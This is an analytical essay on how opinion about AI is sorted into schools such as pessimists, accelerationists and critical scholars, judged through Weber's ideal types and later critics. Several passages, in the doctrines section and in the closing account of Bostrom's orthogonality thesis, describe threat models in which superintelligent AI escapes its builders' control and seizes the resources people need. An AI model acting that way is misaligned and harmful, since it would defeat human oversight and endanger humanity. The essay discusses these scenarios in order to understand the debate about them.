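# Schools of thought about AI: how the debate is sorted into types, and where the types overlap

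## The AI debate and the idea of an ideal type

Since 2023, writers, campaigners and scholars have sorted opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) into schools of thought, with names such as pessimists, optimists and accelerationists. These classifications range from a line or two in a newspaper to projects with diagrams and budgets. Brendan McCord, who devised one for the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, calls his categories "ideal types", a term made famous by the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Readers who know the term's fairly exact meaning will expect different things from such a classification.

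### What people disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about forecasts. People disagree about whether AI systems will remain useful tools for particular jobs or come to outdo people at nearly everything, and whether that would take five years or fifty. They also disagree about whether anyone can control systems that capable, who will get the money and the power, and who will lose their jobs. The rest of the disagreement is about policy, above all how fast to develop AI and who may decide that.

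A person's answer to one of these questions rarely determines their answer to another. Someone who expects very powerful systems soon may want to speed up development because the systems might cure diseases, or stop it because nobody yet knows how to control them. Someone who thinks such expectations are overblown may still want strict rules because today's software treats some people unfairly.

A few terms recur on all sides. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds them. The word "most" leaves room for argument: two people can agree about everything a given system does and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of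 humanity's prospects, so it includes futures in which people survive but never again run their own affairs. (Writers often use the term more narrowly. McCord glosses it as the fear that superintelligence may kill everyone.)

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two people's figures don't show whether they disagree unless both name the event, the date and the conditions. Suppose a researcher gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and gives catastrophe a 20% chance if it does arrive and no chance otherwise. Her p(doom) for the century is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A colleague with the same beliefs who answers on the assumption that superintelligence arrives will report 20%.

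### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. In 2024, a columnist for the British magazine Prospect explained the affair as a conflict between two schools of thought. The board of the nonprofit that owned OpenAI included "doomers", who believed that AI could destroy humanity. The accelerationists, who expect AI to save lives and therefore want it sooner, opposed them.

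The evidence for this explanation is thin. Prospect wrote only that the drama "appeared to be" a debate of this kind. Its column names no director as a doomer, and the one accelerationist it names, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, was not on the board. The directors publicly gave a different reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI commissioned that review and released only the summary, so it doesn't settle the question, and fear of AI may well have made some directors quicker to distrust Altman. The dismissal, Altman's return and the loss of trust are on record, but the claim that a clash of two philosophies caused the vote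 is conjecture.

The conjecture also assumes that "doomers" and "accelerationists" are groups with members, and that the members act as we would predict from the label. Whether such labels can support this assumption depends on what kind of concept they are.

### Weber's ideal type

Weber described the ideal type in *Die "Objektivität" sozialwissenschaftlicher und sozialpolitischer Erkenntnis* (1904), an essay on objectivity in social science for a journal he had just begun to co-edit. He started from the premise that any part of social life has endlessly many features, so even a single act of exchange can't be described completely. Yet historians write of "feudalism", "imperialism" and "individualism". Where do such words get their content, if not from a list of facts?

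Weber answered that the scholar makes the concept. She starts from an interest, such as how medieval towns earned their living, and picks out traits that bear on it. These traits may be strong in some towns, faint in others and absent from the rest. She exaggerates them, leaves out everything else, and combines them into a consistent picture. Weber called this step a "one-sided accentuation", and he called the product, in this case the "city economy", a utopia, because no actual town is like it. The scholar then compares each real town with this construct to see how closely it matches, and tries to explain the differences.

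People with different interests construct different ideal types from the same facts. Weber thought one could draw many different pictures of "capitalistic culture", each with a fair claim to the name as long as it took its traits from reality. On this view, it is useful to ask what each map of AI opinion is for, but not which one is true.

Weber wrote at length about how ideal types are misread. One mistake is to treat the type as an average, as if the "city economy" were the average of all towns. Another is to treat it as a model of how things should be, but Weber remarked that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. He knew that the two senses of "ideal" are easily confused, and his example was the many books on the "essence" of Christianity that mixed what was characteristic of the religion with what their writers thought worth keeping. People who sort the AI debate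 into schools run the same risk when they belong to one of those schools. A final mistake is to treat the type as a category that real cases belong to. A real town differs from the type to some degree rather than being an instance of it.

In his sociology of politics, for example, Weber asked why people accept a ruler's commands as valid and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, built three ideal types of legitimate rule. People obey *charismatic* authority because of the leader's extraordinary personal qualities, *traditional* authority because of long custom, and *legal-rational* authority because the command follows from impersonal rules. A modern tax office comes close to the legal-rational type, since the taxpayer owes the money to whoever holds the post.

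A hereditary monarch might win a popular war and also sign the bills that a parliament passes. Custom gives him the crown, victory gives him his subjects' devotion, and statute makes his signature binding. Sorting him into one type of authority discards the information about the other two. Comparing him with all three types shows how far his authority rests on each, and a researcher can then ask which ground his subjects fall back on when the grounds conflict, such as when he refuses to sign a bill.

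Some cases fit none of the three types well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber was unsure where to put democracy. In one place he seems to treat it as a fourth type. In another he treats it as not legitimate rule at all, because when the rulers and the ruled are the same people, nobody rules over anybody. In a third he treats it as a weakened form of charisma, which citizens transfer to their leader by voting. The lack of a clear place for democracy is a large omission in a theory of modern politics, yet Weber's reputation as a political thinker still rests mostly on the three types.

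### Boxes, family likenesses and measuring rods

It helps to set the ideal type beside two other kinds of concept that labels for opinion can express.

The strictest kind of type is a class with necessary and sufficient conditions. Suppose a pollster defines a doomer as anyone whose p(doom) exceeds 50%. Everyone then either is or isn't a doomer, even someone at 49%, so it makes sense to count doomers. The definition may be silly, but it is clear enough that two pollsters who apply it to the same answers will get the same total.

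A looser kind of concept requires most of the features on a list but no particular one. Suppose the list has five features (a high p(doom), a belief that superintelligence is near, distrust of the AI companies, support for a pause, and donations to safety research) and any four are enough to qualify. Five people could each lack a different feature and all qualify. Any two of them would share three features, but no feature would be common to all five. The type would still have definite members, who could be counted.

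The ideal-typical doomer holds all five views, in an extreme form and for connected reasons, and may not exist. Actual people resemble him to different degrees, and counting their views does not settle whether they belong to the type. Later writers did not always use ideal types this way. The economist Ludwig von Mises agreed in *Human Action* that an ideal type is not a class concept, because its description does not supply features that settle who belongs, and he added that a case need not show every feature. But he let the features decide, by and large, whether a case belongs to the type, which brings his version closer to the four-out-of-five list than to Weber's measuring rod. Writers on AI often make a similar slip when they introduce a pole of opinion and then list its members.

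### What could count against an ideal type?

An obvious difficulty with Weber's version is that a counterexample can't refute an ideal type in the way that a black swan refutes "all swans are white". Finding a town unlike the "city economy" doesn't refute that type, because nobody said that any town was like it.

Weber accepted this and used it as a method. For example, he wrote, one might argue that in a society organized strictly around handicrafts, land rent would be the only source of accumulated capital. Suppose a historian finds that medieval capital also came from other sources. If the reasoning behind the type was sound, she learns from the mismatch that medieval society was not, in certain respects, a strict handicraft society, and she knows where to look for the other elements.

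That may be too convenient, but an ideal type can still go wrong in several ways. Its parts may contradict each other, or be connected only by the author's assertion. The claim that a particular case comes close to the type is factual and may be false. The type may also be useless. Weber allowed one test of the construct as a whole, which is whether it succeeds in revealing how real events are connected, what caused them and why they matter. A type fails this test if it sheds no light on any case, or less light than a rival does. *Ideal Types and the Problem of Reification* makes the related point that scientists abandon or modify their constructs because they believe in a reality independent of those constructs. Without that belief, they would have no reason to change a construct that didn't fit.

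The paper's title names the error that worried Weber most, reification, which means treating a type as a thing in the world. People who reify a type force the facts to fit it, or write as if the type itself caused events. "Accelerationism won at OpenAI" is an example of this error unless the writer can say which people did what, and why.

Carl Hempel, a German-born American philosopher of science, wanted a stricter test. He and Ernest Nagel spoke on concepts and theories in the social sciences at an American Philosophical Association symposium in December 1952, and Hempel's contribution later appeared as *Typological Methods in the Natural and Social Sciences*. He separated several things that scholars call types. Some are plain classes, and others are extremes, the two ends of a scale along which real cases lie. For extremes, he required a rule that orders the cases. The rule must determine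 which of any two people is nearer the pole, and if Ann is nearer than Ben, and Ben nearer than Cora, then Ann must be nearer than Cora. Without such a rule, a map with "poles" of opinion can't show who is nearer to a pole.

Ideal types in Weber's sense are more ambitious, because their users want to explain things with them. Hempel replied that a concept by itself explains nothing. Its author must also state general hypotheses that connect its features, and must tie its terms to something observable so that the hypotheses can turn out false. Ideally, the hypotheses also follow from a wider theory. Hempel's model was physics. No real gas obeys the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, exactly, but physicists know that real gases approach it at low pressure and high temperature, and they can calculate the error under other conditions. Social scientists who blame "disturbing factors" for every misfit, without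 saying beforehand which factors count, make their type impossible to refute and so leave it without empirical content.

By this standard, "the doomers on the board removed Altman" explains the OpenAI vote only if a general rule holds, for instance that directors with a high p(doom) will vote to slow a company down even when doing so seriously harms the company. That might be true, but to test it, someone would have to measure the directors' beliefs by some means other than their vote, and then look at other boards.

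Weber's defenders answer that Hempel has mistaken the purpose of ideal types. Physicists study a single gas as an instance of a law, but historians want to understand a particular town or quarrel. For them the most general laws are the least informative, because they leave out nearly everything that made the case worth studying. *A Re-Examination of the Ideal Type Concept* considers the claim that ideal types are temporary aids that must eventually be replaced by concepts with measurable definitions. It interprets Weber as granting that types may prompt such work but still giving them a lasting role, since only they can account for what makes social facts matter to the people who study them. *Weber's Ideal Types as Models in the Social Sciences* (2010) compares ideal types to models, beginning with a scale model of the solar system. The model's builder can leave out the moons, and the omission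 does not refute the model.

Alfred Schutz, who built on Weber's work, answered the symposium directly in *Concept and Theory Formation in the Social Sciences* (1954). Unlike gas molecules, people have opinions about what they and others are doing. They sort each other into types before any scholar studies them, so the scholar's types are constructs built on top of theirs. The AI debate is a good example, since its participants label themselves and their opponents.

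The reply succeeds for description and fails, I'd judge the evidence to suggest, wherever a writer goes on to predict or explain.

Someone who uses "existential pessimism" to predict how a director will vote needs the kind of law Hempel asked for, but someone who uses it only to set out an argument in its purest form does not. *A Re-Examination of the Ideal Type Concept* also reports a further problem raised by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, that an ideal type combines elements that may vary independently of each other. The pure type combines a high p(doom) with support for a pause, but it would take surveys to find out whether the two go together in actual people.

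### Schools and camps

Prospect described a fight among directors as a debate between schools of thought, conflating schools with camps. A *school* is a set of claims about AI connected by shared premises. A *camp* is a social group with its own institutions, funding and loyalties, whose members need not share every claim.

The medieval Church achieved an unusual unity of belief and conduct, but Weber thought that a record of what individual believers had in their heads would have been a chaos of contradictory ideas and feelings. Historians put together "the Christianity of the Middle Ages" out of that chaos, although the Church itself did have clergy, land and courts. A common label can also hide a conflict of interests. Weber's example was "the interests of agriculture", which covers both farmers who want land prices to rise because they are selling and farmers who want them to fall because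 they are buying.

Payrolls, grants, votes and friendships show who is in a camp, while a person's arguments and answers to detailed questions show how close they are to a school. Signing an open letter, such as the March 2023 call for a pause in AI development, shows that a person was willing to join others in one demand, but people can sign for quite different reasons. Being paid by a safety organisation does not prove that someone has a high p(doom), and plenty of people with a high p(doom) have never met anyone from such an organisation.

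A camp can therefore have members, and a list of them can be right or wrong. If a school is an ideal type, people can only resemble it more or less closely. "She is a doomer" may mean that she belongs to a camp or that her views are close to the ideal type, and one can be true while the other is false.

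## How a map of AI opinion is built

Anyone who sorts opinions about AI makes five decisions, though few people write them all down. They choose a unit, which may be a person, an organisation, a text or a single claim. They choose dimensions on which these units can differ, such as how soon someone expects AGI. They divide each dimension into a few possible answers, name some of the combinations, and place cases under those names. Political scientists treat this kind of sorting as a craft with its own methods, and *Putting Typologies to Work* (Collier, LaPorte and Seawright, 2012) connects it with both concept formation and measurement.

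A map of opinion can be judged partly by whether its categories are exhaustive, meaning every case fits at least one, and exclusive, meaning no case fits more than one. Weber's ideal types don't have to meet either standard. But both matter when a mapmaker lists a school's members or adds up its money, because the mapmaker is then using the schools to sort cases.

### Eighty-one combinations, three names

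Suppose a map sorts opinion by four questions, each with three possible answers. Will AI match people at most tasks within ten years, later, or never? Will its makers keep control of it, perhaps keep control, or lose control? Will most people benefit from it, or some, or hardly anyone? Should development speed up, continue at its current pace, or slow down? If any answer to one question can go with any answer to the others, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. A map with three schools, each representing one combination, covers just under 4% of them.

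An imaginary population has one person for each of the 81 possible combinations of answers. Assigning each person to the school with which they share the most answers shows how well the schools fit them. The example generously assumes that the three schools disagree with each other on all four questions, which makes them as distinct as possible. Three people match a school completely, and 24 match one on three answers. Another 36 share two answers with their nearest school and one with each of the others. The last 18 share two answers with each of two schools, so the choice between those schools is arbitrary. In total, 54 of the 81 people, or two-thirds, hold no more than half the views of any school.

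People aren't spread evenly across the possible combinations of views. If nearly everyone held one of the three pure sets, the map would leave out very little. Finding out whether they do requires surveys, not just arithmetic.

A mapmaker can reduce the 81 combinations to a manageable number in several reasonable ways. She can drop combinations that contradict themselves or that she has never known anyone to hold, and she can merge similar ones when the difference doesn't matter for her purpose. She can also allow two answers to each question instead of three, which leaves only 16 combinations. Dropping combinations because she has never known anyone to hold them is risky, since a set of views may be missing from conferences and newsletters and still be common among people who never write about AI.

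### McCord's two axes and his money

McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, puts pessimism at the bottom of his map, optimism at the top, and "means-oriented" movements on the left. He thinks many existing movements belong on the left because they ask how to reach a goal, such as survival or growth, without asking which goals are worth having. His own institute does ask this, so it presumably belongs on the right. Pessimists and accelerationists are separated on the vertical axis, while the horizontal axis mainly distinguishes both groups from McCord.

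The essay has no rule for checking who is more means-oriented than whom, and one critic, R. J. Snell, would place McCord himself on the left. In *Ethics Won't Save Us From AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Snell argues that McCord treats reason as an umpire between competing views, a tool that can't determine what is good. On Snell's reading, the third way is also about means. The two men may understand "means" differently, and Hempel's demand for an ordering rule was supposed to prevent that sort of dispute.

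McCord's pessimist pole combines three sub-schools that he describes as now "profoundly entangled": longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good per dollar) and rationalism (a movement for clearer reasoning that grew out of blogs, including that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone). *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, from the Washington think tank Third Way (unconnected with McCord's "third way"), treats AI pessimists and effective altruists as separate groups that have converged politically, and notes that not all effective altruists believe in AI doom. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and rarely thinks about AI is therefore hard to place on McCord's map but not on Third Way's.

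Readers who commented on the essay at the Cosmos Institute found other faults. One complained that "existential pessimism" is the wrong name for a field whose founders were mostly very optimistic about technology. Another said the essay left out the critical rationalism of Karl Popper and David Deutsch, which holds that knowledge grows through guesses and the correction of errors, and which has its own account of optimism. The complaint about the name points to a real ambiguity in the vertical axis, because a person can be hopeful about technology in general but gloomy about one technology, and a single line from pessimism to optimism can't show both.

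McCord also measures the schools' influence by money, though he grants that there are many ways to quantify it. He first put existential pessimism at $883 million of "total economic activity" over ten years, then raised the figure to about $1.5 billion because of previously unreported gifts.

As the correction suggests, gifts make up a good part of the total, so the measure favours a school that depends on donations. Accelerationists need donations less. Investors and companies put their money into products, and no one records it as support for a philosophy. McCord's essay opens with an example, the $400 million sale of two AI start-ups he had founded. That sum is 45% of his original ten-year figure for pessimism. The sale doesn't count as support for a school of thought, but wealth like this can buy influence too. The measure also omits influence that costs almost nothing, such as an argument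 that many engineers find convincing.

Some funding is hard to assign to one camp. Michel Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has given more than $530 million to work on the risks of advanced AI. It also gave about $30 million to OpenAI when that company was still a nonprofit. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in the AI company Anthropic, and the stake is now worth more than $500 million. The money that went to OpenAI and Anthropic could count as pessimist because of who paid it, or as accelerationist because the recipients build powerful AI. McCord has to decide which before he can colour it blue (his colour for pessimism), and ideal types have no exact boundaries that would settle the question.

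McCord has also varied the number of categories. When he announced the Cosmos Institute later in 2024, he wrote on its site of "two main views" in the debate. On a podcast by the investor Joe Lonsdale, *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, he distinguished four approaches: doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. An official who wants licences for AI models but doesn't expect the end of the world is a regulator in the four-part version, but can only be a lukewarm pessimist in the two-view version. The shorter list is fine for introducing an argument against two extremes, but the longer one shows that it isn't exhaustive.

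### Three doctrines from two questions

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, maps opinion using only forecasts. It sorts experts' published statements into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. The four authors work at ControlAI, a campaign group, and at Conjecture, an AI company. They explain in a summary, *Three main views on the future of AI*, that they made the map because people outside the field often hear only one story about AI, depending on their friends and social media feeds.

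According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else. On this view, once AI systems can do AI research, progress depends on how good the systems already are, so the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its systems to develop weapons and defences that can easily disarm any rival. According to the extinction doctrine, superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved the alignment problem. Almost any goal such a system might have requires energy and materials, so it eventually takes what people need to live. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to do some or most human work, but not to make sovereign states or the economy obsolete. They may think this will be wonderful or dreadful.

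The scheme can be reconstructed from two questions. The first is whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing political and economic order. People who think it won't hold the replacement doctrine. People who think it will are divided by the second question, which is whether the builders will keep control of their system. Those who expect them to keep control predict that one builder will dominate, while those who expect them to lose it predict that humanity will die out or permanently lose power. Amadori and colleagues say that control "underlies the divergence" between dominance and extinction.

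This tidy scheme shows that people in the dominance and extinction doctrines agree about nearly everything except control, which a line from pessimism to optimism hides. But its categories don't cover every view. Suppose three countries build superintelligence in the same month, each controls its own, and they deter each other. AI has overturned the old order and its builders are in control, but nobody dominates. Dominance follows only if a small lead also becomes decisive, which the scheme assumes instead of treating as a third question. Similarly, the scheme has no doctrine for someone who expects a superintelligence that nobody controls to treat people well.

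A map of forecasts also leaves out what people want. McCord reports that some accelerationists think humanity may have to pass the baton to machines. If they mean this literally, they expect much the same event as Yudkowsky and would share the extinction doctrine with him, though the prospect appals only him. Grouping them together would look absurd in a guide to political alliances, but it makes more sense for the paper's purpose, which is to work out how states might act on different expectations. A government that holds the dominance doctrine may take extreme measures to stop a rival's AI programme, and one that holds the replacement doctrine will see those measures as a provocation.

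The paper acknowledges that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge. It names three people who fit relatively cleanly: Yudkowsky, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who thinks current methods will not lead to human-level AI. It lists p(doom) estimates ranging from 0% for LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky, but sets no threshold for placing someone in the extinction doctrine.

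Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is hard to classify. Amadori and colleagues say that his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* can be considered to embody the replacement doctrine, because in it AI automates most jobs and speeds up science without upending the geopolitical order. They also cite the essay under dominance, for the idea that democracies could use a lead in AI to promote democratic reform abroad. By their definitions, nobody can fully hold both doctrines, because dominance includes the claim that a single actor could gain control over all the others, and replacement denies it. One passage of an essay may well support dominance and another replacement, so the contradiction arises only when a mapmaker classifies the whole essay or Amodei himself. The mapmaker then has to choose one doctrine or record how much of each Amodei holds.

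### One manifesto for each group

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses the text as its only unit of analysis and looks for sociotechnical imaginaries. This term, from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, means visions of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions support, and people act out in public. The paper covers three groups: those who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars, who put present harms first.

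One text represents each group. The text for existential risk is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so their text is Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The critical scholars' text is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who previously co-led an AI ethics team at Google.

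The map is built by asking four questions of each text: what the future should look like; who wins, who loses and which values count; what part science and technology play in history; and whether the course of AI is already set or people can change it. MIRI wants humanity to survive, Andreessen wants abundance, and DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities. MIRI thinks everyone loses if a superintelligence is misaligned, while Andreessen sees builders obstructed by regulators and sceptics, and DAIR sees communities exploited by elites. On science, MIRI expects AI to take over discovery, Andreessen thinks technology can solve every material problem, and DAIR holds that declining to build something can be the right decision.

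Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the groups beforehand, based on how each assesses risk, and then used these questions to describe them. This is a legitimate procedure, but it can't establish whether there are three imaginaries or seven. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this limit, calling their analysis a snapshot and leaving a comprehensive taxonomy to future research.

With only one text per group, readers also can't separate the group's views from the author's. Andreessen's manifesto is the work of one venture capitalist, and the DAIR document is about how to do research. An essay by another critic of present harms might answer the question about the future differently. And because the paper places only three texts, each in a category chosen to contain it, nothing could overlap. Overlap does appear when the paper turns to governments. It finds that Britain's AI Security Institute addresses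 both catastrophic risks, as the existential-risk group would like, and bias and other near-term problems that concern the critical scholars.

The study's most interesting claim is that all three texts give deterministic answers to the last question, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy: a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and resistance from communities for DAIR. This seems to stretch the word "deterministic", since someone who says "if nobody acts, things will go badly" believes that action can change the outcome. Nearly every call to action has this form. Oldenburg and Papyshev deliberately chose texts in the style of manifestos, so the similarity they found may reflect that style more than beliefs about AI.

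The three groups also appear elsewhere under other names. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, part of a speaker series at Harvard, brought together "accelerationists", "safetyists" and "skeptics", recognisably the same groups. The agreement may reflect a real division in the debate, or it could equally mean that people who write about the debate have learned the same three categories.

### Tribes and factions

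Justen's guide began as a talk for journalists new to AI. Unlike others, he sorts social groups rather than doctrines. (He discloses that Coefficient Giving, one of the main organisations he describes, funds his employer.) He defines a "tribe" by four features. Its members think that AI is more than a new product or the subject of their day job. They share core beliefs and ways of framing AI, feel camaraderie with people who share those beliefs, and have some common infrastructure, such as events, funding or online forums.

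Under these criteria, Justen describes an AI safety tribe, an "Ethics & Bias" tribe that has grown into a wider left-leaning coalition, and e/acc, an online accelerationist movement whose outlook has carried over to what he calls the Tech Right. He also includes the populist base of Donald Trump's movement. The criteria are most useful for ruling groups out. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, have many readers and a distinct set of beliefs, but nobody hosts conferences or lobbies politicians for the idea. University researchers lack a shared, passionate ideology about the future of AI. China hawks don't qualify because everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and the hawks disagree about how to do it. Some would deny China advanced chips, while others would sell chips freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

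So the guide can't cover every opinion about AI. Members of a tribe must see AI as more than a product, which leaves out many people who think it is just a product, however common that view is. The tribes can also overlap, since a person can attend two sets of conferences. Justen warns that views within a tribe vary a lot, so knowing someone's tribe isn't enough to know their exact beliefs. In the terms of the previous section, he has mapped camps. He may not apply his criteria evenly, though, because the events and funding of Trump's base belong to a political movement that long predates its interest in AI.

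Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, sort people by the words they use about AI's dangers, which they treat as clues to motives. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, their 2023 essay on the website Schneier on Security, identifies four vocabularies (safety, ethics or integrity, security, and economics) and groups them into three factions. The "doomsayers" talk about safety and include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The "reformers" talk about ethics and integrity and include Gebru. The "warriors" talk about national security and competition, and Schneier and Sanders include in this group both people with real fears about China and people who hope to make money.

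The last faction exposes the weakness of the method because it combines people with different motives. Schneier and Sanders say that some warriors are sincere and that others have "a simple motivation: money". If the same words can come from either motive, then sorting people by language and sorting them by interest will give different maps, and Schneier and Sanders use both without saying which has priority. Their essay also has no separate category for accelerationists. The investor Reid Hoffman, whom they quote as wanting to accelerate technology, is grouped with the warriors, alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, whom they describe as asking for regulation. The essay is useful as a guide to rhetoric, since a reader who hears "safety" or "security" in a parliamentary hearing will have some idea of what argument will follow. But speakers can change their vocabulary to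 suit their audience, so the same person can fit more than one faction.

The two maps also differ in how they treat the same talk about China. Schneier and Sanders group people by how they talk, so they count the warriors as a faction. Justen requires a tribe's members to agree on something more definite than a slogan, so the China hawks don't qualify as a tribe.

### The line and the horseshoe

The simplest map is a straight line with doom at one end and boom at the other, which shows roughly how good or bad someone expects AI to be. It covers everyone with an opinion, but only trivially, since any opinion falls somewhere on the line. There may be few people near the ends. The newsletter Slow Boring suggests that relatively few of those who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed, and that there may be only a handful of true accelerationists who want silicon minds to displace us,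 though this is a columnist's impression and not a count.

Other maps place the two extremes close together. In late 2024, the newsletter From the New World described an "AI trident", which sorts people by how much spiritual significance they give to AI. The most hardcore accelerationists and the doomers both give it ultimate significance, and so form a horseshoe. The trident also groups milder optimists with people who have short-term worries, because both think AI resembles earlier technological changes. It puts Hinton on the "eschatological" side and LeCun on the secular side, with a middle category for people who see some spiritual significance in media technologies generally but expect neither utopia nor doomsday. *AI as a psychosocial singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly observes that doomers and accelerationists "branch from a common worldview".

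Each person's expectation of AI can be scored from −1 (catastrophe) to +1 (paradise). A doomer at −1 and an accelerationist at +1 are then two units apart, the maximum, and someone at 0 who expects little change is one unit from each. If the signs are dropped, so that only the size of the expected change counts, the doomer and the accelerationist are both at 1, and the person at 0 is still one unit from each. The straight line shows direction, the trident shows something close to size, and a horseshoe shows both.

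The horseshoe still fails for people who expect enormous change but don't know which way it will go. If someone gives equal odds to catastrophe and paradise, her average expectation is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0. That puts her beside people who think AI is a fad on the straight line. She has no place on the horseshoe, because its middle is for small changes and its ends are for one-sided ones. Amodei partly fits this profile. He puts the chance of catastrophe (including deliberate misuse) at 10–25%, but also hopes for cures for most diseases. A full grid of size and direction would have room for him somewhere between its two "large change" corners.

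*AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, comes close to such a grid by dividing the debate into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and skeptics. Judging by the names, the cheerleaders like AI but don't expect it to transform the universe. The writer counts himself among the skeptics, who object to harms that are happening now. This division splits the secular side of the trident, whose members agree that AI is not unprecedented but may agree on little else.

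A further difficulty applies only to From the New World, which asks how much AI matters to a person's religious worldview. That is not quite the same as asking whether AI will change everything. An atheist can believe that superintelligence will kill everyone next decade and see nothing spiritual in it. If the mapmaker calls that belief religious anyway, the category reflects the mapmaker's interpretation as well as people's stated beliefs.

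### Five people on three maps

The table below places Yudkowsky, Amodei, Andreessen, LeCun and Gebru on three maps. "Placed" means the mapmakers put the person there, by name or by discussing the person's views under that heading. "Inferred" means they didn't classify the person, so the placement is based on their definitions.

| | Amadori and colleagues: forecasts | Oldenburg and Papyshev: visions in texts | Justen: social groups |
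|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extinction (placed) | Existential risk (inferred, through MIRI) | AI safety (placed) |
| Amodei | Replacement and dominance (placed in both) | Between existential risk and accelerationism (inferred) | AI safety, but contested (inferred, through Anthropic) |
| Andreessen | Replacement (placed) | Accelerationism (placed) | e/acc, later the Tech Right (placed) |
| LeCun | Replacement (placed) | Nearest to accelerationism (inferred) | No tribe (inferred) |
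| Gebru | Replacement (inferred) | Critical AI scholarship (inferred, through DAIR) | Ethics & Bias (placed) |

Seven of the fifteen placements are inferences, and some are less certain than others. Gebru's placement in critical AI scholarship is fairly safe because her institute supplied the text for it. LeCun is placed near accelerationism because he is optimistic about AI and jobs, but his doubts about current methods count against this. He doesn't fit any of Justen's tribes, since the guide doesn't mention him and people who combine optimism with scepticism about AGI don't form a group with its own conferences.

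All three maps separate Yudkowsky from Andreessen, LeCun and Gebru, but they differ on whether he belongs with Amodei. Sorting by forecasts separates the two men, because Amodei's essays describe a world in which people keep control. Sorting by social ties puts them in the same tribe, since Anthropic grew out of worries about safety and has clear connections with the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Justen notes that this tribe is divided over Anthropic, with people close to Yudkowsky seeing it as hypocritical and people close to Open Philanthropy seeing it as the cautious company that may prevent disaster.

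The oddest result is that Andreessen and Gebru both fall under the replacement doctrine. They are opponents on the other two maps, and in his manifesto Andreessen treats concerns like hers as an obstacle to progress. But Amadori and colleagues ask only whether AI will upend the basic order of states and economies. Both seem to answer no, since Andreessen compares AI to electricity and microchips, while Gebru rejects grand stories about superintelligence and concentrates on the harm existing companies do. They disagree about whether AI's results are good, but the doctrine includes people on both sides of that question. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that it is the most varied of the three, and in practice it includes everyone who doesn't expect superintelligence to upend the world.

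The horseshoe groups the five differently again. It puts Yudkowsky close to the hardcore accelerationists. Andreessen's manifesto may have something in common with theirs, but his comparison of AI with electricity counts against putting him there too. The newsletter itself places LeCun on the secular side, and Gebru probably belongs there as well.

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* proposes its own three-sided map, which groups Gebru with different people again. It places her among the "pragmatists", who worry most about powerful people using AI to harm others, along with the national-security writers Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind. Gebru is concerned about the people who run large technology companies, while Kitchen and Lind are concerned about America's foreign enemies, especially China. Schneier and Sanders would divide this cluster between their reformers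 and their warriors.

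## Pessimism, optimism and accelerationism

Nearly every map described so far has a place for people who fear that AI will destroy humanity and another for people who want more AI sooner. A fair ideal type of either view includes its supporters' reasons. Pessimists make one long argument in which each step depends on the earlier ones, while accelerationists make several separate arguments, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

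### The pessimists' argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first two steps in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Since this skill can serve any purpose, he concludes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. For example, a superintelligent system might aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

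Bostrom uses an example from Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a really intelligent being would see that such a goal was pointless. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and planning is what would make a machine powerful. Even if some moral truths would motivate every fully rational being, a system could lack that kind of rationality and still outwit everyone. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that bad goals are likely.

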